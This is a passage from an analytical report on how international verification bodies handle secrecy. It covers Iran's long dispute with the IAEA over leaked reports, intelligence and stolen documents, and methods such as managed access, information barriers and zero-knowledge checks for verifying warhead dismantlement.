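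Other international bodies have similar gaps. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2018) reviewed whistleblower policies across the UN system and found that many organisations had no independent appeal when their ethics office rejected a claim of retaliation. Transparency International points out that staff of such bodies have little or no protection from national whistleblower laws and depend on the protections their employer provides. The tribunal in Geneva is outside the employer's control, but Whelan's case took six years, and success there is far from assured. In February 2025 the tribunal dismissed the retaliation claims of Francesco Zambon, who had reported misconduct at the World Health Organization. Six campaign groups protested in the Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement*.

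An assessment body would need a better channel than these, because its papers would consist mostly of debatable judgements that outsiders could not check. An author who disagreed with a paper should be able to attach a dissent at the same classification, so that everyone who reads the conclusion also reads the objection. The body would need a small panel of outside experts anyway to test its staff's judgement, and that panel could also hear complaints. The rules would have to state that telling the panel a secret is never a breach, and its members' jobs could not depend on the head of the organisation.

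At the OPCW, such a panel could have compared Henderson's calculations with those of the three experts without identifying the experts, and could have asked the mission why it had dropped the toxicologists' opinion. Russia would probably have rejected any answer that blamed its ally, but other governments would not have had to rely only on the word of the Director-General, whose report was in dispute.

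## Iran's dispute with the IAEA over leaks and intelligence

The IAEA's longest dispute over secrecy is with Iran, a government under investigation. Since 2005 Iran has complained that the agency's reports reach the press too early. It also says that the agency relied on foreign intelligence Iran could not examine, and that information from inspections helped Iran's enemies kill scientists and choose targets. The IAEA in turn says that Iran has been collecting the agency's confidential documents. Some of these charges are better supported than others. Since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, it has been hard to distinguish the damage done by the leaks from the damage done by the bombing.

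### Reports that reach the press within hours

On Friday 13 November 2026 the IAEA sent its member states a confidential report on Iran, and the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) described it the same day. A copy of the story on the Lebanese site Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, is timed at 12.17 GMT, early afternoon in Vienna. The press usually gets these reports this quickly. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) is dated Thursday 4 June 2026, and according to AFP's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*, AFP saw the agency's report that day.

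As early as March 2005, an Iranian delegate, Cyrus Nasseri, told the Board that the agency had not kept Iran's information secret despite repeated requests, and that threats of military attack made this more worrying, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Expresses Concern to IAEA on Revelations of Confidential Information* (2005). Iran repeated the complaint that September in a formal letter (INFCIRC/657). It asked the Director General to consider "the potential threat of armed attacks against nuclear facilities", and objected that Western media always had his restricted reports before the Board met. It also accused an unnamed Board member of disclosing information that the agency had shown it for comment, according to the Tehran legal scholars Ranjbarian and Kamalinejad in *تعهد آژانس بین‌المللی انرژی اتمی به حفاظت از اطلاعات محرمانه هسته‌ای ایران* (2014).

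Iran sent the IAEA a letter about confidentiality dated 8 June 2010 (*Communication Dated 8 June 2010 Received from the Permanent Mission*, 2010). Two days later it warned that if confidential information leaked again, its first response would be to withdraw its consent to the inspectors concerned. It objected to two inspectors the same day. The IAEA (2010) replied, without mentioning leaks, that it had full confidence in both inspectors and that its latest report on Iran was "fully accurate".

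Iran gained more through diplomacy than through threats. It had objected to IAEA reports that listed how many centrifuges it had installed and how much uranium it had fed into them. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than a hundred states, took up the objection in 2012 and 2013. Ranjbarian and Kamalinejad record that in May 2013 the Director General left some technical details out of his report for the first time.

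The leaks continued. In June 2020 Russia's envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, complained that a report had reached Western news agencies minutes after Board members received it, according to TASS's *Iranian report leak reveals lack of confidentiality in IAEA*. That December Reuters published Iran's plan to install three more cascades (linked sets) of centrifuges at Natanz. Iran had disclosed the plan to the agency in a confidential letter. Its ambassador, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the resulting report was in the media before Board members could find it, according to the Financial Tribune's *IAEA Slammed for Breach of Confidentiality*. In November 2026 Iran's foreign ministry spokesman called the leaks a structural and intentional flaw in the agency's management and blamed American and European pressure, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility*.

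Iran is right that the agency's reports leak, since news agencies openly say they have seen them. But nobody has shown that the Secretariat leaks them on purpose, and the way the agency distributes them makes it nearly impossible to find out who does. In the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Gharibabadi counted more than 1,000 people with access to the reports through GovAtom, the agency's website for governments. Some had left their diplomatic posts but still had active accounts.

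Suppose each of those 1,000 people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing a given report to a journalist. The chance that at least one of them would do so is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent.

With 35 readers, one for each government on the Board, the chance of a leak would be a little over 3 per cent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the example shows how a report can leak most of the time even though almost every reader is discreet.

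Every reader also receives the same text, so investigators can't match lines quoted in a news story to a particular copy. An access log records who opened the file, but not who then spoke to a reporter. The agency could hide small differences in each government's copy, but a careful leaker would paraphrase, and diplomats need identical copies of a text they are about to negotiate over. The June 2026 report also went in parallel to the Security Council in New York, so people who received it there could have leaked it too.

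Iran wanted the agency to send the reports only to Board members. That would reduce the risk from careless readers and forgotten accounts, but would do little to stop a government that leaks deliberately. If Ulyanov was right about the 2020 report, Board members were the first to have it.

### How much the reports should contain

Iran's legal argument about the contents of the reports is stronger than its suspicions about the leakers. Its safeguards agreement lets the agency publish only summaries, and only with Iran's consent. In the 2021 letter Iran pointed out that the reports give some quantities to the gram and describe how it builds and runs its facilities. It also argued that the Board needs Iran's consent to make a report public.

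The agency can reply that the agreement makes an exception for the Board, which needs more than a rounded total to judge whether Iran is hiding something. For several years the Security Council also required the Director General to send it all his reports on Iran, and it circulated one for general distribution in its *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2011). Even Ranjbarian and Kamalinejad, who mostly take Iran's side, mention doubts that the Director General could write a clear report with all the details removed.

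Part of the dispute is about how the IAEA marks its reports on Iran. In 2021 Iran asked for every report on its programme to be stamped "confidential". The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), from September of that year, has the weaker marking "For official use only" on its cover, although journalists call these reports confidential. A stronger marking would make it clearer that a leaker had broken the rules, but it would not make the leaker easier to find.

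Iran also asked for a Confidentiality Commission like the OPCW's. This was a strange choice, because the IAEA's model safeguards agreement already offers a stronger remedy, binding arbitration. Iran's letter does not mention arbitration, perhaps because Iran would find it hard to win. Ranjbarian and Kamalinejad interpret the agency's duty as one of means, which requires it to take every precaution but not to guarantee that nothing will leak. Iran would therefore have to show which precaution the agency had neglected. According to the Director General's reports, by 2012 the agency had further limited staff access and introduced security training for all employees. These measures do not prevent a diplomat from forwarding a report.

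### Intelligence that Iran could not examine

The most serious accusations against Iran began with papers from a foreign government. The papers, which the IAEA called the "alleged studies", were more than a thousand pages of correspondence, reports, presentations and drawings that appeared to describe Iranian work on a nuclear weapon. Iran called them forgeries.

In the November 2011 report that the Security Council circulated, the agency explained why it found the information "overall, credible". The papers were technically complex and agreed with one another, and they included everyday correspondence from people running a project. More than ten governments had supplied other information consistent with the papers, such as purchasing and financial records and details of foreign travel. The agency had also gathered its own evidence, including satellite images and interviews with members of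 the Khan network, and had questioned the government that supplied the papers about its forensic tests and sources. In a 117-page reply in 2008, Iran had confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations but dismissed the rest as fabricated.

This is a reasonable way to test a document, but Iran could not use most of these tests. The agency showed Iran some of the material in 2008, but the suppliers did not let Iran examine the originals, so it could not check the paper or the computer files for signs of forgery. ElBaradei, then Director General, urged the suppliers to let the agency give Iran copies. A government accused on the basis of forged papers would have been in the same position as one lying about genuine papers.

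Protecting the source also weakened the IAEA's own checks. Hibbs (2012) explains in *Intel Inside* that a government will degrade photographs of a secret site before giving them to the agency, which makes them harder to authenticate. Counting the governments that supply the same information can also mislead, because intelligence services share what they know, and ten governments may be repeating what one of them learned from a single defector. Records of purchases and travel are better evidence because the agency can compare them with what a seller or another country knows.

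The suppliers could also leak their own intelligence. In late 2012 the Associated Press published a graph that it described as an Iranian document showing calculations about a nuclear weapon. It said officials from a country critical of Iran's programme had leaked the graph to support their argument that Iran must be stopped. Amano, by then Director General, refused to confirm or deny that the agency knew of it. After talking to people who might know, Hibbs concluded that it probably did, and that its staff had debated whether the graph was genuine. Originator control bound only the agency, so a government could give the IAEA a paper in confidence and later publish it when that suited its policy, and the agency could not then tell the public about its doubts.

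Russia called the agency's growing use of outside information "intelligence-driven" safeguards. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said Western countries wanted to use it to enter the "national security domain" of developing states. Hibbs thought the agency had sound reasons for using such information, since Iraq and others had hidden nuclear work from its inspectors, but he also thought the agency's credibility ultimately rested on the director general's judgement. ElBaradei had correctly rejected intelligence in 2003 that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and his successor, Amano, accepted the intelligence on Iran in 2011.

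Later evidence mostly supports Amano. In its final assessment in 2015, the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and that some work had continued afterwards, with no credible sign of any after 2009. In 2018 Israeli agents stole more than 100,000 documents about that effort from a warehouse in Tehran. The documents are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they too reached the agency through an adversary of Iran. Inspectors later found uranium particles at places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites, which gave the agency physical evidence that is harder to dispute than documents.

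An assessment body would receive similar material, such as a tip that a state was hiding dangerous research. It could ask the supplier to let a few independent experts examine the original, even if the accused state could not see it. The body could then tell that state which tests the experts had run. If the supplier refused, the body could still use the tip to decide where to look, but should hesitate to base a public finding on it.

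### Scientists and targets

Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020, and Israeli strikes killed more in June 2025. Iran says the IAEA helped make the killings possible. In December 2012 a foreign ministry spokesman claimed that some of the killings had resulted from the disclosure of information given to inspectors, as Ranjbarian and Kamalinejad report. In September 2026 Iran said that breaches of confidentiality had exposed information later used to sabotage nuclear sites under safeguards, according to *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026) by IRNA, Iran's state news agency.

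The accusation has also become more personal. In a November 2026 interview with the Russian broadcaster RT, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current Director General, had "become one of our enemies" and was relaying information to Iran's other enemies. The IAEA did not immediately respond, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). The Turkish state news agency Anadolu's report on the interview, *İran* (2026), gives no example of information that Grossi allegedly passed on.

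The killings and the attacks are well documented. The agency undoubtedly held information that would have helped the attackers, since its inspectors meet Iranian scientists, ask to interview others, and know the layout of the plants. Any link between that information and the killings or attacks is inferred.

The attackers could have learned the scientists' names from other sources. In March 2007 the Security Council published a sanctions list that included Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom assassins killed in 2020, and Fereydoon Abbasi, who survived a bombing in 2010 and died in the strikes of June 2025. Israel obtained the stolen archive in 2018. Foreign intelligence services had given the IAEA many of the names in the alleged studies, so those services already knew them. Inspectors might still have added something useful, such as where a scientist now worked. The best evidence for Iran's charge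 would be a detail that only inspectors knew and that the attackers then used, but Iran's public statements do not identify one.

The suspicion is not absurd, however, because governments had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. Ranjbarian and Kamalinejad also cite a 1981 IAEA bulletin in which, they say, the agency acknowledged that an inspector had passed secret information about Iraq's nuclear programme to a member state. If they are right, Spain was wrong to tell the negotiators of the Additional Protocol that the agency had never had a problem with confidentiality. North Korea also accused Secretariat officials in 1994 of systematically giving its information to the United States.

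The agency has answered such accusations only in general terms. When Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, said the IAEA would pass information to Washington if Iran accepted wider inspections, the agency's press officer declined to comment on the remark but said the IAEA took great care to protect confidential information, Dawn reported. The agency can hardly be more specific, because a detailed defence would reveal what its inspectors had learned and who had seen it. An outside auditor with access to the logs could check an accusation about a particular name or site without publishing the details. In the 2021 letter, Iran asked for an investigation of Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards about whom it had complained repeatedly, but did not specify what he had disclosed.

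Reports that nobody leaked could also have helped the United States and Israel bomb Iran. The United States sits on the IAEA's Board and Israel is a member of the agency, so both were authorised to read about Iran's facilities. Rules that keep out unauthorised readers would not have stopped them.

### Iran's copies of the agency's papers

On 31 May 2025 the agency made an accusation of its own, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It told member states that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had actively collected and analysed highly confidential documents belonging to the agency. Grossi called this "bad" and contrary to the spirit of cooperation, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. He also said that it dated back several years, as Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025)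 reported. (The public learned all this because Reuters had seen the report.)

The documents included questions that inspectors planned to ask at coming inspections, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) by the Institute for Science and International Security, the research group that Albright founded. Such a list is among the most useful things a state under investigation could steal, even though it contains no weapon secrets, because it shows what the inspectors suspect and what they have not noticed. Officials could then prepare a consistent story or clean a site before anyone asked to see it. They might also work out who had tipped off the agency.

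The agency's claim that Iran had its documents is stronger in one respect than Iran's claims about the scientists, because an organisation can recognise its own documents even if it does not know how they got out. But the agency has not published the evidence, so outsiders must take its word, much as Iran had to with the alleged studies. In its official reply, which the IAEA circulated, Iran called the report's content, tone and scope "highly objectionable".

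How Iran obtained the documents is unclear. MEMRI's *U.S.-Based Saudi Journalist Tweets Iranian Intelligence Ministry Document* (2022) describes a paper suggesting that IAEA employees passed secret information about the investigation to Iran in 2004, early in the investigation. A handwritten note marks the paper for Fakhrizadeh. A journalist critical of Iran tweeted the paper, and nobody has shown that it is genuine. Theft from a computer or help from another member state would also fit what Grossi has said.

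In June 2025 Iranian media published papers that they said Iran's intelligence ministry had obtained. The papers supposedly showed the IAEA colluding with Israel and giving it scientists' names, but no outside body appears to have authenticated them. Iran was asking others to believe secret documents of uncertain origin, as the IAEA had done over Iran's objections. If the papers are genuine, they support part of the IAEA's complaint, because Iran must have taken them from somebody's confidential files.

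### What the attacks changed

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined. Iran concluded that the agency had helped bring about the attack. The timing makes this understandable, but Israel could not have planned such an operation overnight, so the vote could at most have affected its timing or Israel's justification for it.

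On 2 July 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian put into force a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It barred inspections without approval from Iran's Supreme National Security Council and made cooperation depend on the safety of nuclear sites and scientists. On 28 February 2026, during talks between Washington and Tehran, the United States and Israel attacked again. Both campaigns hit nuclear sites repeatedly, according to AFP. Before the first campaign, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors last saw it on 10 June 2025 and do not know what has happened to it since.

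| Date | What changed | Iran's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | Iran objected to two inspectors | Leaks and a disputed report |
| May 2013 | The agency left some technical details out of its report | The reports disclosed too much |
| June 2025 onwards | Inspectors could not visit the bombed sites or check the enriched uranium | Danger at the sites and the threat of further attack |
| July 2025 | A law suspended cooperation | The attacks and the agency's conduct before them |

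Over twenty years, the agency had lost individual inspectors, some detail in its reports and a good deal of trust because of the leaks. But Iran had not cited them as a reason to end inspections altogether, and inspectors lost access to the main sites only after the bombing. In October 2021 Iran threatened to review its dealings with the agency because of disclosures, but its spokesman said that work under the safeguards agreement would continue anyway, according to IRNA's *Iran urges IAEA to halt disclosure about confidential information* (2021).

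Iran's treatment of the Bushehr power reactor also suggests that the attacks mattered more than the leaks. Inspectors went there from 12 to 15 September 2026, and the Associated Press reported in November that it was the only facility they had inspected "since last June". An IAEA report on Bushehr could leak as easily as one on any other site, so if leaks were the main obstacle, Iran would have had reason to keep inspectors out of Bushehr too. The comparison is imperfect, because Bushehr runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and probably has fewer secrets to protect. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) likewise reports that Iran has let inspectors into some undamaged sites and refused them access to the bombed ones.

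The attacks have also made Iran's old complaint more serious. An inspector's report on a damaged site would describe which rooms had survived and where the uranium was. The agency needs this information to account for the material, and a government planning another strike would also want it. Before June 2025 Iran could point only to the threat of attack, as Nasseri had, but two of the governments entitled to read the reports have since bombed the places described in them.

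The agency answers, with good reason, that Iran's obligations did not end when it was bombed. Unless inspectors look for the uranium, nobody can rule out that Iran has moved it. In June 2026 the Board demanded access and an account of the material but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association thought the Council was unlikely to respond, since Russia and China can veto any action there.

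Iran's objections that day concerned the attacks. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Iran also considered it "irrational" to expect normal safeguards under continuous aggression, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. Two weeks later, Pezeshkian said Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. This suggests Iran is also withholding access as a bargaining chip, since an agreement alone would not make the bombed sites safer.

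### The exchange of November 2026

In the report that leaked on 13 November, the IAEA told its members that Iran would not discuss resuming inspections while the American president kept threatening Iranian nuclear sites. The agency called its lack of information "a matter of proliferation concern" and asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return. It said it could resume work at short notice.

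Iran had also written to the agency about a new American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. It stressed that the agency must keep its work confidential and ensure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" what it knew. Within hours, the Associated Press had described this letter in the same story.

The reward gives Iran a more concrete argument than most of its earlier ones. An IAEA employee or a diplomat with a GovAtom account might know something worth a share of $20 million, which is far more than most people could lose by being dismissed. There is no sign that anyone at the agency has taken the money. But the government offering it helps oversee the agency as a Board member, and the agency's staff secrecy rules cannot stop a member state from trying to buy what the staff know.

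Confidentiality was still a secondary point in Iran's public case. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Najafi told the Board on 19 November that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect and punished the victim of an attack. Better secrecy might make it easier for Iran to readmit inspectors, but Iran has made their return depend mainly on an end to military threats, which the IAEA cannot bring about.

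## Checking a weapon without learning its secrets

An agency cannot leak a secret that it never received. When inspectors examine documents at the plant and leave them there in locked cabinets, the agency's files hold no copies, but an inspector still reads the documents. Under managed access, the host negotiates limits on what inspectors see at a site. An information barrier is stricter still, because equipment measures the secret object and shows inspectors only a yes or no.

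### Managed access

Both treaties let a state hide things from inspectors, provided the inspectors can still check what they came to check. Under the OPCW's annex, the state may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, and the team must work in the least intrusive way that still lets it complete the inspection. Hosts can cover machines, clear desks and keep inspectors to agreed routes. In a challenge inspection, the host can ask the inspectors to enter only a certain number of rooms, which they pick at random.

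Random choice helps because the host cannot know which rooms to clean up. Suppose a building has 50 rooms and the inspectors may enter ten. If the state has hidden something in a single room, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding it. If a banned activity takes up five rooms, the chance that they enter at least one of them is

1 − (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 69 per cent.

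The method is therefore much better at finding a production line than a filing cabinet, and 40 rooms stay private either way.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, allows managed access to protect commercial secrets and information that could help someone build a weapon, or to meet safety and security rules. A state can tell the agency in advance where it expects to need managed access. The restrictions must not prevent the agency from obtaining credible assurance that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

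If the restrictions leave a question open, the state is responsible for offering other proof, as at the OPCW. Under the protocol, a state that cannot open certain places away from its nuclear sites must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency by other means, without delay. It does not have that alternative for a building on a nuclear site, where it can limit what inspectors see but has to let them in. Putting this burden on the state makes sense because only the state knows what else it could show.

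Managed access works well when the secret is irrelevant to the inspection, as a paint recipe is when inspectors are looking for nerve agent. It doesn't help much when a state claims to be dismantling nuclear weapons, because the inspectors need to check the secret object itself.

### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 Russia, the United States and the IAEA began to study how the agency could monitor plutonium and highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons. Each state would decide what to submit, but could not take it back. Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project throughout its six years, warned in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that monitoring could be delayed by decades if the two governments first converted the material into forms that revealed nothing about weapons.

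The participants first looked for an instrument that could not pick up weapon secrets, but every method they considered could reveal them if inspectors saw the raw data. They decided instead to let the instruments measure without restriction and to hide the raw data from inspectors.

They also had to choose what to prove. According to Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, the most ambitious of four options was to follow warheads from the moment they came off their missiles. The parties settled for accepting secret objects without trying to establish that they were warheads or parts of warheads. Proving that would have required reference warheads for comparison and raised far greater security concerns. The check would show only that a container held a significant amount of weapons-grade plutonium. (The participants had not finished a method for uranium when the project ended.)

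The measurement was to work as follows:

1. The host places a sealed container inside a large closed box. The inspectors never see the object.
2. Detectors in the box record the gamma rays and neutrons that the object gives off.
3. A computer in the box works out whether plutonium is present, the ratio of two plutonium isotopes, and the mass of the plutonium.
4. The computer compares the ratio and the mass with thresholds that the parties agreed beforehand and that are not secret.
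5. For each of the three attributes, the box shows a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail.

A security system would disable the box if anyone opened it. Inspectors would seal the container and monitor it until it reached a conversion plant, where the agency would measure it again. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar report from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, describes how the plant would turn the plutonium into an unclassified form out of the inspectors' sight. Inspectors could measure what came out by normal methods. Once a year they would enter the plant under managed access to confirm that weapon parts were not accumulating there.

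Testing whether a weapon's mass is above a threshold conceals the actual mass only if the threshold stays fixed. If inspectors could reset it after every measurement, they could halve the range of possible masses each time, and ten answers would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. Because answers that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret, the host has to control how many questions inspectors ask as well as what each answer reveals.

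The agency also learns far less from the lights than from ordinary safeguards, where it accounts for material by weight. Somebody could remove a little plutonium from a container and still get three green lights, so the scheme depended as much on seals and cameras between measurements as on the box.

### Who can trust the box?

The host has to be sure the box leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be sure it isn't rigged, so each side would like to be the last to examine it in private. If the IAEA supplied the equipment, the host would check it using undisclosed methods, and the agency would then have to make sure the host had not altered it. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) says the host might also reject the equipment without giving a reason, or never return it. If the host supplied the box, the host could wire the green lights to come on whatever was inside.

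The host's security officials largely won this argument. Shea reported that the country using the equipment would have to build and certify it, and that the IAEA could not use its normal authentication methods. He called authentication the agency's most challenging task.

One remedy was to test the box with plutonium samples that should pass and others that should fail. A green light for a sample that should fail would expose a crude fraud. But the host's security officials would also have to certify the samples, and a more sophisticated device might give correct results during tests and false ones afterwards. Mayhew reports that the three parties also agreed to design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together, and to keep doing so while it was in use. That would have made it harder to hide a way of cheating in the design, though each side would still have had to watch the finished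 box.

### Why nobody used it

By November 2001 Russia and the United States were close to agreeing on a model agreement. But both countries had new presidents who were less interested than their predecessors, and a separate deal on disposing of plutonium had drawn attention away. In September 2002 the parties announced that the study had fulfilled its mandate. Shea later said the new administrations had decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Either state could still have negotiated its own agreement with the IAEA, but neither did.

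The working group concluded in its final report that no technical problem would prevent the IAEA from carrying out such checks, and Mayhew attributes the failure mainly to bad timing. Politics did end the project, but the technical conclusion seems too optimistic, since the IAEA still had no agreed way to authenticate the box. The parties also had not agreed on when plutonium counted as permanently unusable for weapons, or on an official cost estimate, though one unofficial figure was $10 million a year.

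American and Russian laboratories kept working without the IAEA. They demonstrated a prototype in 2009 and tested it as late as 2010, to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. This is good evidence that a box can reassure a host, but much weaker evidence that it can reassure an inspector, because the IAEA would have had to authenticate the equipment separately.

### The exercises in Norway and Britain

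Britain and Norway tried to find out how much an inspector from a country without nuclear weapons could safely learn. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010) describes a June 2009 exercise in which the two countries swapped roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb called Odin, and British officials played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

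Torland made the inspectors hand over phones and watches and change their clothes. It issued numbered notepads and read the notes before releasing them. Escorts kept the visitors out of marked zones, and shrouds covered sensitive equipment. But at times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. The shrouds worried the inspectors because they could also have hidden a container for smuggling material out. Some of the inspectors' seals peeled off the painted walls.

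The two countries had jointly designed an information barrier for the exercise, using ordinary commercial electronics. The host could swap the barrier's modules at the inspectors' request, and the inspectors could take the replaced ones away to look for alterations. After use, they could check every module except the one that had processed the data. The device deleted its measurements as soon as it showed a red or green light.

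The inspectors used the device four times, and each time it confirmed that what the exercise called weapons-grade plutonium was present. Everyone knew that the object contained cobalt, and the software tested for cobalt. A green light therefore means only that the object passed the software's test, whatever the parties call it.

The inspectors were highly confident that they had followed the same object through the whole process, but they could not prove that it had been an Odin bomb to begin with. The two governments call this the initialisation problem. If a state brings a convincing fake to the first measurement, perfect seals afterwards will only show that the inspectors followed the same fake throughout.

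A second exercise, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, went worse for the inspectors. The hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. They withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the weapon container was made. The Norwegian inspectors therefore could not judge whether their seals would work on it, nor could they identify ways someone might remove material. The two countries' report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), concludes that hosts and inspectors need to settle detailed procedures before a visit, because a cautious host that improvises will restrict too much.

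The information barrier did better. Its developers tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay, Scotland, in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. They still called it a research tool and warned that it would be challenging to use in an actual inspection.

Norway and the United Kingdom also distinguish trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. Hosts and inspectors grew friendlier during the 2009 exercise. Friendliness makes the work easier but can lead inspectors to mistake a pleasant host for an honest one. An American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed that confidence could be easily disrupted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

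### Zero-knowledge checks

One way around the initialisation problem is to compare each object with one that everybody accepts as genuine. Inspectors might choose a deployed weapon at random, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. Every later object then has to match this template, or "golden copy".

The comparison must not reveal what the template is like. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and physicists have adapted the idea to warheads. In one version, they fire neutrons at the object and count how many pass through. They also put a foil in the beam, and the host keeps the foil's thickness secret.

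As a simplified example, suppose the object lets through a fraction *a* of the neutrons and the foil a fraction *b*. The inspectors learn only the product, *a* × *b*. If it is 0.12 for both the template and the candidate, the two objects let through the same fraction. But that fraction could be 0.3 if the foil lets through 0.4, or 0.6 if the foil lets through 0.2, and the inspectors cannot tell which. They have to make sure that nobody changes the foil between measurements, because a different foil could disguise a fake.

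Earlier versions recorded the results digitally, which brought back the problem of trusting the box, because a modern chip has millions of parts too small to check by X-ray. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) replaced the digital equipment with a circuit of about 500 ordinary electronic parts and no software. It counts neutrons only in time windows that the parties have agreed, and shows the total on a row of lights. The raw signal passes through only 15 of the parts, so a host worried about leaks can focus on checking those.

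They tested the circuit with highly enriched uranium standing in for a genuine component and depleted uranium for a fake. The result was a ratio between the counts in two time windows:

| Target | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium (genuine) | 0.372 ± 0.008 |
| Depleted uranium (fake) | 0.482 ± 0.016 |

The gap is about six times the combined uncertainty, so the circuit clearly distinguished the targets. However, the targets were simple plates, and their enrichments differed as much as uranium allows. The team has not yet tested plutonium, a realistic weapon shape, or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. Using a simple circuit also doesn't rule out tampering with the detector, power supply or cables around it.

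For the remaining question of trust, Kowitt and colleagues point to an earlier proposal. The inspectors supply *n* copies of the equipment, the host takes all but two apart, and the parties use the surviving pair interchangeably. The chance that a malicious substitution escapes detection is then

2 ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)],

or about 2 per cent with ten copies. This holds if a cheat needs both surviving copies to be rigged. If a single bugged copy were enough to steal the secret, it would have a 2-in-*n* chance of surviving, which is 20 per cent with ten copies. The host would need a hundred copies to bring that down to 2 per cent.

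*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes that each state declare its warheads by publishing a cryptographic commitment for each one. The commitment hides the warhead's entry until the state reveals it, and prevents the state from secretly changing the entry in the meantime. Zero-knowledge proofs would show that the hidden entries obey the treaty's limits, and the state could update the entries several times a day. These methods can prove that a declaration is consistent, but inspectors would still have to establish that the warheads exist and that the state has left none out.

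An assessment body could use a simpler form of commitment to expose forgeries, by publishing a digital fingerprint of each restricted paper, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters the text. If a hostile government released a doctored version, anyone could check that its code didn't match the published one, without the body having to release the original. But a thief who leaked the true text could use the same code to prove that it was genuine.

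No one has yet used any of these methods to verify a real disarmament agreement. Under past American and Russian treaties, inspectors confirmed the destruction of missiles and bombers, but the last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state. IPNDV, a partnership of more than 25 countries, nevertheless concluded in its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* that multinational monitoring should be possible, though tough challenges remain. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where diplomats practised verifying warheads in a tabletop exercise.

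### What a yes or no leaves out

An information barrier can check only what the parties designed it to check. Norway and the United Kingdom point out that inspectors can confirm only what the host has declared, and that the equipment cannot test for a minimum mass unless the host has indicated one. Such a test would not have detected Iraq's hidden nuclear programme.

People assessing a new danger have to start before anyone knows the right question to ask. They must work out what could go wrong, how likely it is and which obstacles remain, and a detail they overlook may change the answer. They have no golden copy to compare it with, and a government that saw only a red light would not know what to do. Somebody therefore has to read the assessment itself, and the body holding it has to decide who may do so and where they may keep it.

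Once an assessment has identified something specific to look for, inspectors might be able to test for it without learning a site's other secrets. The Trilateral Initiative could share its thresholds with everyone because they were not secret, but with a new danger, what inspectors test for may itself be secret. A test for one crucial step would show everyone who saw the test which step was crucial.

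## Carrying the rules over to biology, AI and catastrophic-technology assessments

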